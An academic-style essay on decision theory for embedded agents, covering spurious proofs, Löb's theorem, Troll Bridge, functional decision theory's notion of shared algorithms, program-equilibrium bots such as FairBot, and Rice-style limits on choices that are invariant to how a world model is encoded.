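Suppose the agent tries 0 first for both bills. If PA proves that the agent won't take the bill listed first, PA also proves "if I take that bill, I get 0", since the "if" part is false. The agent records 0 for that bill and at least 0 for the other, so it takes the other. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it does prove that the agent won't take the bill listed first. The agent therefore gets $10 if the programmer lists the bills as ($5, $10) and $5 if the order is reversed. Even a weak invariance principle would rule out this dependence on the order of the options.

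### Acting against proofs about oneself

Nesov proposed a remedy, which Slepnev presents in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether its proof system proves that it won't take some action a. If so, it immediately takes a. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, this rule never triggers, because taking a would make a theorem false. A sound system therefore contains no proof that the agent won't take a given action.

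This is enough to rule out spurious proofs in simple problems. Suppose the system proved both that one-boxing leads to 42 and that it leads to 1,000,000. Together these would imply that the agent doesn't one-box, which the system can't prove. So each action has at most one provable payoff, and in Newcomb's problem that is the payoff one would work out by reading the code.

The remedy also preserves the difference between the two programs that return 10. A proof that "10 if agent() is 1, else 5" equals 10 would also prove that the agent doesn't return 2, and the agent's own system has no such proof. Someone with a stronger system can run the agent's reasoning and prove that the two programs are equal. The agent can't prove this itself, so it can still see that its choice matters.

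Trying the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the 10, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for the 10, and would then take some action that PA had proved it wouldn't take. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best available action. Modal updateless agents, defined in the logic of the □ operator, likewise go through the outcomes from best to worst and take the first action that provably leads to one. Slepnev's original agent was also partly protected, because it kept the highest payoff it could find.

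Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the remedy wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent free to edit its code might not keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, which is undefined if the action has probability 0. A rule of immediately taking any action with probability 0 may raise that action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

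A designer could instead make the agent act at random now and then, so that it is never certain of its choice. MIRI gives two reasons why this isn't enough. First, an agent might believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to be a disaster, because the damage would cause other malfunctions too, and it would always go left for that bad reason. Second, deliberate experiments at unpredictable moments give better evidence, but only about what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. For example, an agent working as a security guard might get away with stealing once at random, but an interviewer who can read its source code won't hire it if its policy is to steal.

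### Provable equivalence and true equivalence

An agent with an oracle treats two world programs the same way if PA proves that they return the same number. In that case, PA proves "if the agent returns a, the utility is u" for one program exactly when it proves it for the other. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev points out that the agent can therefore unscramble any rewritten program that it can prove equivalent to the original.

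The agent doesn't respect equivalences that are true but not provable. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a suitable program, with these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PA is consistent | 10 | 5 |
| PA is inconsistent | 0 | 5 |

PA is consistent, so the second row never applies, and this program returns the same value for each action as the plain program "10 if agent() is 1, else 5". Eisenstat's agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Given the plain program, the agent finds that proof immediately, takes action 1 and gets 10.

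When the agent reads Eisenstat's program, it gets only 5. Suppose PA proved that action 1 leads to 10. The agent would then take action 1, and PA could prove this by checking the successful search. PA would therefore prove that the outcome is 10. But action 1 leads to 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 2.

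Playing chicken doesn't help here. To prove that the agent won't take action 1, PA would have to prove that the search fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any search fails would again amount to proving consistency.

A stronger proof system helps. If the agent may also use "PA is consistent" as an axiom, it can prove that action 1 leads to 10. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a general theorem about "provably extensional" problems, in which agents that act alike provably get the same outcome. On such a problem, a modal updateless agent does at least as well as any given modal decision theory, provided that its proof system can prove which action the other theory would choose and what outcome would follow. But this means choosing the proof system to suit the problem. One can write a new version of Eisenstat's program that refers to the consistency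 of the stronger system, and the agent will fail again. No computable agent could detect every true equivalence, because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

The phrase "PA is consistent" also leaves a choice of encoding unstated. Expressing it in arithmetic requires a formula that picks out PA's axioms, and the logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that the choice of formula matters. He put the axioms in a fixed order and counted a sentence as an axiom only if no contradiction follows from the list up to and including that sentence. Because PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly PA's axioms. Yet PA can prove that no contradiction follows from the axioms described in this way. Any proof of a contradiction would use some axiom that comes last on the list, and the description excludes that axiom because a contradiction follows from the list up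 to that point. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, which covers only descriptions that tell a program how to list the axioms. Feferman's description instead requires an endless check for contradictions.

If Eisenstat's program used Feferman's description, PA could prove that action 1 leads to 10, and the agent would take action 1. The agent would choose differently even though the axioms and payoffs would be the same.

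### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* uses a similar world to examine whether such an agent is making a mistake. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for not crossing. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose PA proves P and the agent crosses anyway. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0, so PA has proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes. PA is then inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves P, P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent does not cross.

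The argument for not crossing is that an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is safe must have proved that PA is consistent. PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent, so crossing would be a sign that the agent's reasoning had broken down. But an agent that crossed without thinking about it would get 10. The cautious agent treats crossing as evidence of a fault that crossing would not cause, much as EDT treats smoking as evidence of the lesion. Anyone who accepts the causal theorist's verdict on smoking should probably think that the agent ought to cross.

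### Proofs of limited length

No real agent has an oracle. An agent that searches for a limited time can find different proofs about two provably equivalent programs, so it loses even the invariance that the oracle provides. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. It receives a proof from a separate search program, checks that the proof is valid, and takes the action that the proof shows to be best. The search program looks for a proof that action 1 leads to 5 and every other action to at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

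That search program is malicious, but an innocent one could do the same. Suppose a programmer adds a long, pointless calculation to the branch that gives 10. The natural proof that this branch is better gets longer because it has to follow the calculation. The spurious proof doesn't depend on the branch, so its length stays about the same. An agent that checks short proofs first may then take 10 in the original program and 5 in the padded one. If the padded branch instead gives 0, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

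The length limit also affects what an agent can know about itself. Slepnev's first agent can't normally prove which action it will take. If it proved early on that it wouldn't take action 2, it could add a line showing that action 2 would bring an enormous payoff, and would then take action 2. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that this argument fails for proofs near the maximum length, which leave no room for the extra line. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

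### Proof length as a guide

Proof length might distinguish good proofs from spurious ones. At a MIRI workshop, researchers conjectured that if PA has a short proof that A implies B, and no proof or only a much longer one that A implies not-B, then B really is what would happen if A were true. Garrabrant presented this as an informal conjecture because there is no agreed definition of what "really would happen" when A is mathematically impossible.

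Eisenstat devised his program as a counterexample to the conjecture. PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, by much the same reasoning as in Troll Bridge, but doesn't prove that action 1 leads to anything else. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. It seems far more natural to say that the agent would have got 10.

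Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues that we should trust this intuition because the proof runs "causally backwards", from the action to the successful search that must have caused it, and from there to the inconsistency of PA. CDT blocks such reasoning in a causal graph by cutting the arrows into the act, but nobody has an equally good way to block it in a mathematical proof. The counterexample also works for an agent that considers only proofs up to length n. PA can then prove that action 1 doesn't yield 10 with a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that it does yield 10 must be longer than n.

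*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a second version based on the distance from a set of axioms to a statement, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction* later developed a way to assign definite values to statements about impossible worlds based on proof length, which required generalizing probability distributions.

Even a successful version would have trouble with representation invariance. Slepnev notes that tweaking the formal system can make some proofs longer than others. If what would have happened depends on proof length, it also depends on how the axioms and rules are written, and two systems with exactly the same theorems could give different answers. Proof length therefore seems a poor way to define what an action would bring about, though a short proof may still be a useful clue for an agent with little time.

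### Doing without impossible worlds

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs counterpossibles, and discusses one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search. Jessica Taylor disagrees in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, takes action X while feeling that it could take Y instead, and later runs A and finds that it outputs X. A world in which A outputs Y is contradictory, so Taylor doubts that any theory could be very informative about it.

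Her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, and it can use whatever "if" statements it can establish about each action. Afterwards, the statements about Y are true only because their "if" part is false. Slepnev's agents work roughly this way. The view explains why the agent benefited from being unable to prove that two programs were equal, since the dependence on its choice exists only from its own standpoint.

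The drawback is that an observer with more computing power can't easily use the same statements to judge whether the robot chose well. Spurious proofs also remain a danger. Taylor thinks nonrealists probably have to play chicken, and agrees that Troll Bridge is then a problem for them. Demski suggests that they use conditional probabilities instead of "if" statements. Defining these in the usual way, as the ratio P(A & B)/P(A), doesn't block the Troll Bridge argument, but he thinks an agent that treats conditional probabilities as basic could avoid both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem.

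Taylor now prefers her second alternative, on which the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and so a different program, B, and it would have seen B when it looked at its code. That world is consistent. Spurious proofs no longer work, because they start from the fact that program A outputs X, and the robot doesn't assume it would still be running A if it took Y. But its programmers would then have written B, so on this view the robot has to suppose a different past whenever it supposes a different action.

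Demski objects that those different pasts may be misleading. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world where somebody built a robot that goes right despite this experience. That world could be very unlike the real one, and going right might yield 100 there. The robot might then go right repeatedly because a robot like it does so in that higher-yielding world.

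Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimizer going right when left is clearly better, and that it is more natural to suppose the robot isn't a perfect optimizer. Even if she is right, this doesn't answer the objection that the robot learns little about its actual options from the payoffs in the imagined world. She compares the case to the smoking lesion and expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. If it does, it will be unattractive to anyone who thinks EDT gets the smoking lesion wrong.

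She suggests, without claiming a finished theory, that the robot's world model could map each policy to a distribution of observations. Such a model has an input again, so two versions that map each policy to the same distribution are extensionally equal, and a procedure can safely ignore differences in their code. But something still has to supply the mapping. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most of the work is in writing a decision problem as a world with a gap for the agent. People who pose such problems can do this because they are outside them, but the agent has to find the gap from inside.

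## When two processes count as running the same algorithm

In Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes only if it can prove that agent2() returns the same number as agent(). Similarly, an FDT agent has to know which physical processes run its decision algorithm, because those are the ones that change when it supposes a different output. But in the physical world, it isn't given the source code of everything. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that you control what your twin's algorithm does because it is the same algorithm as yours.

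FDT's recommendation can depend on whether two processes count as running the same algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, FDT one-boxes if the predictor runs the agent's algorithm. Otherwise, it holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and two-boxes, as CDT does.

### Two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact, of the kind FDT relies on, about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever we would expect none and omits it wherever we would expect one. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If "−" has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there write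 "−" in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which interpretation is correct.

His argument against FDT then runs:

1. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs.
2. The choice of interpretation is arbitrary.
3. FDT's recommendation depends on whether the predictor's process runs the agent's algorithm.

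So FDT recommends one-boxing under one interpretation of the predictor and two-boxing under another. MacAskill adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a process can run many algorithms at once, because these accounts allow many mappings from physical to computational states. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

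The calculators alone are less of a problem than they look. Suppose the predictor's machine prints "2" for people who will take one box, and an assistant fills the opaque box whenever it prints "2". The box is full for one-boxers whatever "2" means. The agent needs to know how the contents depend on her algorithm, and she can know that without interpreting the symbol.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a program gives its transpose, and the two always play opposite actions against each other. An agent who reasons as FDT prescribes should therefore cooperate with an exact copy and defect against her transpose, which will then cooperate. She doesn't have to decide whether the transpose is "the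 same algorithm". But this helps only when she already knows how the two processes are related, and the economy example shows that she also needs a way to exclude accidental matches.

### Definitions from computer science

Computer scientists have tried to define when two algorithms are the same. Quicksort and mergesort put any list in the same order, but they count as different algorithms. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* uses this example and calls it a subjective decision whether two programs are essentially the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures the idea. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) does define such a relation, but only for programs that take a fixed number of bits as input and produce a fixed number as output.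 A 2025 paper with the same main title as Blass and colleagues' replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs.

Defining "the same algorithm" is difficult partly because an equivalence relation has to be transitive. If no small edit changes which algorithm a program runs, very different programs count as running the same algorithm whenever a long enough series of small edits connects them. Avoiding this requires a sharp boundary, where some small edit does change the algorithm. Using a distance between programs avoids the boundary, but FDT would then need a rule for how much the output of a program at a given distance changes when the agent's own output does.

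FDT could instead require only that two processes compute the same function, since Yudkowsky and Soares describe the decision algorithm as a mathematical function. An agent would then share an algorithm with a twin who compares options by a different method but gives the same answers. But this standard is far too easy to meet for a single decision, where the agent faces one input and gives one of two answers. A coin on a table is also in one of two states. If the agent one-boxes and the coin shows heads, we can label heads "one-boxing", and the coin then counts as running the agent's algorithm.

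### Sudden switches

MacAskill has another objection that doesn't depend on notation. Suppose some physical feature of people, like the lesion, causes both a tendency to one-box and money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and two-boxes. Now suppose an onlooker examines each person for the feature and fills the box if the feature will make them one-box. The onlooker is making a prediction, so FDT presumably one-boxes. We can imagine a series of onlookers, starting with one who barely understands what they are doing. FDT has to switch somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small difference could change what is rational.

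In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski replies that every theory has such switches. An agent who maximizes expected utility prefers an option worth 1 to one worth 0.999, and a tiny change can reverse that preference. CDT also switches at some point as an agent's beliefs about the causal structure change. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ordinary switches happen where the options are almost equally good. In MacAskill's series, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse to $979,000 better in one step.

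Uncertainty would smooth out the step. The advantage of one-boxing would rise steadily with the probability that the onlooker runs the agent's algorithm, just as it does with the probability that her choice influences the box. But if MacAskill is right, there is no fact about the onlooker's algorithm for her to be uncertain about. Demski thinks there must be one, partly because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it runs. He agrees that a successful account should not imply that almost every process runs almost every algorithm, and that finding such an account is a major obstacle.

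MacAskill also points out that predictors can be crude. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor who knows only people's nationality will do better than chance. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing, even though the intuition in favor of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing when the predictor is this weak.

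### Matching by relabelling

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT gives up on defining sameness. The agent starts with CDT's choice, then looks for processes that match its own decision process after a relabelling. Let f be the agent's process and g the other one. A relabelling φ translates inputs and outputs one to one, and the processes match if

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter to the decision. With the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of each output. The calculators match, and the agent can ignore the question of what the foreign minus sign means. A bubble sort and a quicksort match without any relabelling of their outputs, so differences in internal workings don't matter either.

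Next, the agent works out which behavior would be best if the other process mirrored it. It weights the result by the probability p that the match is real, and adopts the behavior only if that beats CDT's choice. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, if the agent would otherwise two-box, the opaque box has a 1% chance of being full, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. One-boxing is worth p × $990,000 + (1 − p) × $10,000, which is more whenever p is above about 0.1%. But if the agent begins 99% sure that the box is full, two-boxing is worth $991,000 under CDT, and the agent two-boxes whatever the value of p.

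The requirement that the agent gain from a match excludes the US economy, at least until someone finds a match there that an agent could use. To establish a match, the agent compares the two processes' code if it can, and otherwise gives both a wide variety of inputs and looks for one where their outputs differ. The coin fails this test because it shows heads whatever the problem. The test also separates a simulator from a predictor who reads a gene. If the transparent box held $2,000,000, almost anyone would take both boxes, and the simulator would change its forecast accordingly, but the gene reader would not.

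Pragmatic FDT accepts sudden switches and adds another, because it holds that the choice should change when the available match does. Its agent two-boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually also if the predictor is a shrewd human judge, but one-boxes if the predictor simulates it. If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality.

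The proposal restores invariance only for re-encodings that the agent can undo. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's own program, but on an unfamiliar machine and with every intermediate result encrypted. An agent that can decipher this gives the match a probability near 1 and one-boxes. A weaker agent might put the probability at 0.05% and two-box, though it would have one-boxed if it had seen the same program in plain form. Under the proposal, both choices are legitimate. That seems better than leaving the choice to an arbitrary interpretation, since whether two processes match on a given set of inputs is a definite fact. But the agent still has to decide which inputs matter, and its skill at finding matches now affects its choice.

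*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the agent's beliefs a similar role. It replaces FDT's impossible suppositions with the agent's beliefs about how similarly other agents function to itself, so that its own choice becomes evidence about theirs.

### Shared algorithms and mere correlation

Using a choice as evidence brings FDT close to EDT, and in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that FDT has no way to remain distinct from it. Bentham's Bulldog asks how other algorithms would differ if the agent's algorithm gave a different answer. The obvious method is to ask how much money she would expect to have if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. But if a gene makes people two-box and the predictor reads the gene, learning that her algorithm one-boxes is evidence that she lacks the gene. The method therefore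 recommends one-boxing where FDT is supposed to two-box. It also recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

One could revise the method to count only news about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog then imagines an algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, harms the person's health and makes them more likely to smoke. Not smoking is now good news about what an algorithm did, so someone using the revised method would still refuse to smoke.

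Pragmatic FDT can handle this example. The agent's answers vary across decision problems, while the other algorithm always reports whether she has the lesion. The two algorithms don't match, so she smokes. The answer is less clear for algorithms that are merely similar, such as those of two brothers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this difficulty affects even Newcomb's problem, because a predictor would rarely run an exact simulation. A match over the few inputs that matter may be enough there, but the agent has to judge how much to trust it.

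Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox. Someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now defects against you in a prisoner's dilemma. If you defect too, you both seem to run the same algorithm, in which case you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you run different algorithms, in which case you should have defected. The paradox arises because your choice determines whether the algorithms match. If sameness means giving the same answers across many situations, your choice in this one can't by itself determine whether they match. But then supposing that you cooperate means supposing that your twin does too, which is a counterpossible because the function you share in fact returns "defect".

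### "This function" and "whatever function I run"

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents can avoid counterpossibles. If a raffle ticket has the number 7 printed on it, the number on the ticket could have been even, although 7 could not. Similarly, "my decision algorithm picks one-boxing" can be about the specific function that the agent actually runs. If that function picks two-boxing, the supposition is mathematically impossible. But the sentence can also be about whatever function she runs, and then it describes a possible world in which she runs a different one. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough to give FDT's usual recommendations, including one-boxing and smoking. Schwarz's earlier suggestion, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", has much the same effect.

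The readings coincide for an agent who is certain that she would still run the same function even if it gave a different answer. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. Few people meet it, because few know which function they run. A program that can read its own source code might meet it, though it would still need counterpossibles. Kocurek notes that FDT was originally meant to guide such artificial agents.

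The second reading also deals with the calculators, because the agent only needs to know how the contents of the box depend on the function she runs, and the notation the predictor uses to record its forecast makes no difference. Kocurek represents an algorithm as a function that gives each option a value in each decision problem, and sets finer distinctions aside. Two programs with different internals therefore count as the same algorithm if they calculate the same values.

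But the choice of reading can change what FDT recommends. Suppose two engineers who have never met write programs that compute the same decision function, and the programs face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. If one supposes that this function has a different output, both programs' outputs change, so each should cooperate. If one instead supposes that the first engineer's program runs a different function, there is no reason to think the second engineer's program would change too, so the first program should defect. Both readings would recommend cooperating if the second engineer had copied the first program. The second reading removes the dependence on notation but makes the choice depend on who copied whom. A causal theorist would call that history part of the model's content, but for Levinstein and Soares it should be irrelevant.

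Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives an example where the second reading looks better. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. If the man instead supposes only that he himself runs a different function, his father's decision stays the same, and he can remain childless.

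Schwarz also explains why impossible suppositions are hard to model. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept that whatever follows from the false assumption would be true if the assumption were. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function picked two-boxing, the opaque box would be both empty and full. If the agent blocks such inferences, her probabilities become incoherent, because she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes.

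It is also unclear what she should hold fixed. Say FDT picks B in one problem and B′ in another. If she can't suppose that it picks A in the first while still picking B′ in the second, she may choose an act because of its advantages in a problem she isn't facing.

Kocurek answers the charge of incoherence by saying that the agent can treat an impossible supposition as a change in what her own words mean. The theorist who describes her keeps the ordinary meanings, and in those terms her probabilities are still coherent. This may well work, but it needs a rule for which new meanings are reasonable, and Kocurek says that which ones are reasonable depends on context. An agent that knows its own code would then face something like MacAskill's original problem, because its choice would again depend on an interpretation.

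### Programs that read each other

The question can be stated exactly in program equilibrium, a part of game theory in which each player submits a program that reads the other's text before choosing an action. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a simple program, due to Moshe Tennenholtz, for getting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But if one player adds a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, both programs defect.

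In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and propose replacing it with FairBot, which cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, which made the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the smaller bill, guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. This holds even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. FairBot doesn't check whether its opponent runs the same algorithm. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

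FairBot and PrudentBot are "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's choices against them and against certain simpler programs. Two programs are behaviorally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that they make the same choice against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent always treats behaviorally equivalent opponents alike, because the statements it checks about one are provably equivalent to those it checks about the other. CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

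Other programs can still treat two agents differently because their text differs. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It therefore makes the same choice as FairBot against every opponent, and no modal agent can distinguish the two. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates with it, so JustBot loses despite behaving the same as FairBot. A good world model has to include the program's text when the environment reacts to code in this way.

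The modal agents' invariance also depends on what they can prove. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs, WaitFairBot, whose members require increasingly strong assumptions about the consistency of arithmetic. Any modal agent that defects against a program that always defects will fail to reach mutual cooperation with every member beyond some point in the family. No real program can search through all proofs, so Critch and colleagues study two programs that search only proofs of up to k characters. These are DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is FairBot with this limit, and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

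DUPOC and CUPOD are transposes of each other, so they must play opposite actions when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector if the proof system is sound, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this holds for every limit k on proof length, assuming a proof system that treats the symbols for the two actions symmetrically, so that swapping them never makes a proof longer. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD's action depends on k. Ten characters are too few to prove that the opponent will defect, so CUPOD cooperates and gets the worst payoff, but with a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

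## Limits on computing an invariant choice

A higher limit on proof length lets CUPOD recognize more of the programs that will defect, but neither a higher limit nor a better method would let it recognize them all. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can always tell, from another program's code, whether that program's input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So if an agent's choice procedure accepts any program as a world model, always halts and treats equivalent programs alike, it must make the same choice for every model.

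### Rice's theorem applied to choice

Let a world model be a program that takes an action, o1 or o2, and either returns a utility or runs forever. Two programs are equivalent if they run forever on the same actions and return the same utilities for the others. A procedure D reads a program's code and picks an action.

Let N be a program that runs forever on both actions, and suppose D picks o1 when it reads N. (If it picks o2, the argument is the same with the names exchanged.) Suppose also that D doesn't always pick o1, so it picks o2 for some program G. For example, G might return 3 for o1 and 7 for o2. Now take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T that does the following with an action:

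1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
2. Return whatever G returns for the action.

If A halts on i, T returns the same utilities as G, so D picks o2. If A runs forever on i, T never reaches step 2 and is equivalent to N, so D picks o1. D's choice would therefore reveal whether A halts on i, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every A and i. So there is no such G, and D always picks o1.

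A constant choice fails even the weakest invariance requirement, because swapping the names of o1 and o2 in a model should also swap the choice. If D may return a set of options, it can meet both requirements only by always returning every option.

A useful procedure must therefore give up invariance, the guarantee of a decision, or some of the models it accepts. An agent that runs the model on each action and waits for the results treats equivalent programs alike, but it may wait forever. If it instead stopped after a million steps and counted any missing utility as 0, it would always decide, but a long, pointless calculation in the branch of G that returns 7 would make it pick o1, much as padding misled the agents with limited proof search.

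### Models that always halt

If there are finitely many actions and every model always halts, the agent can run the model on each action, list the utilities and choose from the list. Equivalent programs produce the same list, so the choice is invariant. No program can check in general whether another always halts, but a designer can write the models in a language whose programs all halt, for instance one that fixes the number of times each loop repeats before the loop starts.

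The list may still take too long to compute. If a policy assigns one of two actions to each of 50 situations, there are 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵. An agent that ran a million policies a second would need about 36 years to run them all.

A model can also have infinitely many inputs. Suppose a model returns a machine's profit for every day from day 0 onward, and the agent must keep or sell the machine. Let D be a procedure that halts with a choice on every program that returns a profit for each day, and that makes the same choice for equivalent programs. By the Kreisel-Lacombe-Shoenfield theorem, D's choice for each model depends only on the profits up to some day, which may be later for some models than for others. D makes the same choice for every other model with the same profits up to that day.

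For example, suppose D sells a machine whose model is "return 0". If the relevant day is day 1,000, D also sells a machine that earns nothing until then and a million dollars every day afterwards. Reading the code doesn't help, even though "return 0" obviously never returns anything else, because D must make the same choice for every program that always returns 0, however obscure its code.

The proof resembles the argument for Rice's theorem. Suppose D sells the machine that never earns anything but, for every k, keeps some machine that earns nothing before day k. One can show that some of the machines it keeps stop earning eventually, and a program can list all the models of that kind. Now write a program T that can read its own code and does the following for day n:

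1. Run D on T for n steps.
2. If D hasn't chosen to sell by then, return 0.
3. If D chose to sell after k steps, find the first model on the list that earns nothing before day k and that D keeps. Return its profit for day n.

If D never chooses to sell T's machine, T always returns 0, so D should have sold it. If D chooses to sell it, T returns the same profits as a machine that D keeps, so D should have kept it. Either way, D treats two equivalent programs differently, which contradicts the assumption.

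Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, conclude that a procedure of this kind can do no better with a program than run it. Reading the code may save time, but any invariant choice it supports could also be reached by asking for outputs.

Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that this conclusion fails if D only has to accept programs from a language in which every program halts. The programs in such a language can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A machine is "tame" if, for every n, some program numbered n or lower returns the same first n profits as the machine does. An agent that reads program 500 needs to check this only for n below 500, because program 500 itself meets the condition for every n from 500 up. The agent can therefore keep exactly the tame machines, and its choice is invariant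 because tameness depends only on the profits.

No finite number of queries would show that a machine is tame. Whatever the first n profits are, the programs numbered n + 1 or lower allow only finitely many values for the next profit, and the machine is not tame if it gives any other value. The earlier proof doesn't apply because the restricted language can't express T, which has to run D.

There seems to be little reason to care whether a machine is tame, and the agent in the example uses very little of the code, learning only a limit on how complicated the profits can be. Hoyrup proves that, in these languages, reading the code never helps in any other way. Hoyrup and Rojas find the same for procedures that accept all halting programs but may never answer, such as an agent that waits until it can confirm some fact about the machine. Richard Friedberg had shown in 1958 that such procedures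 can benefit from reading the code.

### When the arrangement saves work

An encoding can also save the agent work, although the differences between encodings described so far have only made its task harder. Oliva and Zahn discuss maximizing as well as the intensional rule of taking the first item on a list. Maximizing is extensional because the best item is the same in any order.

Oliva and Zahn also ask when a step-by-step procedure amounts to maximizing a preference. A shopper might divide and conquer by choosing from each part of a list, then choosing among the winners without looking back at the parts. They prove that if this procedure is also extensional, the shopper chooses as if ranking all items from best to worst and taking the highest available.

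Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose a shopper prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If she splits [x, y, z] into x and [y, z], y beats z and then x beats y, so she takes x. If she splits it into [x, y] and z, x beats y and then z beats x, so she takes z. Another shopper takes a familiar brand when there are more than ten products and the best product otherwise. His procedure is extensional, but no ranking of the products produces his choices, because removing products he wouldn't have taken can change what he takes.

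An observer who doesn't know the order of a list could record every item that a shopper takes from the same set under at least one order. The threshold shopper then appears indifferent among the items above the threshold and appears to prefer them to the rest. A shopper who takes the first item appears indifferent among all items, as does anyone with an intensional procedure.

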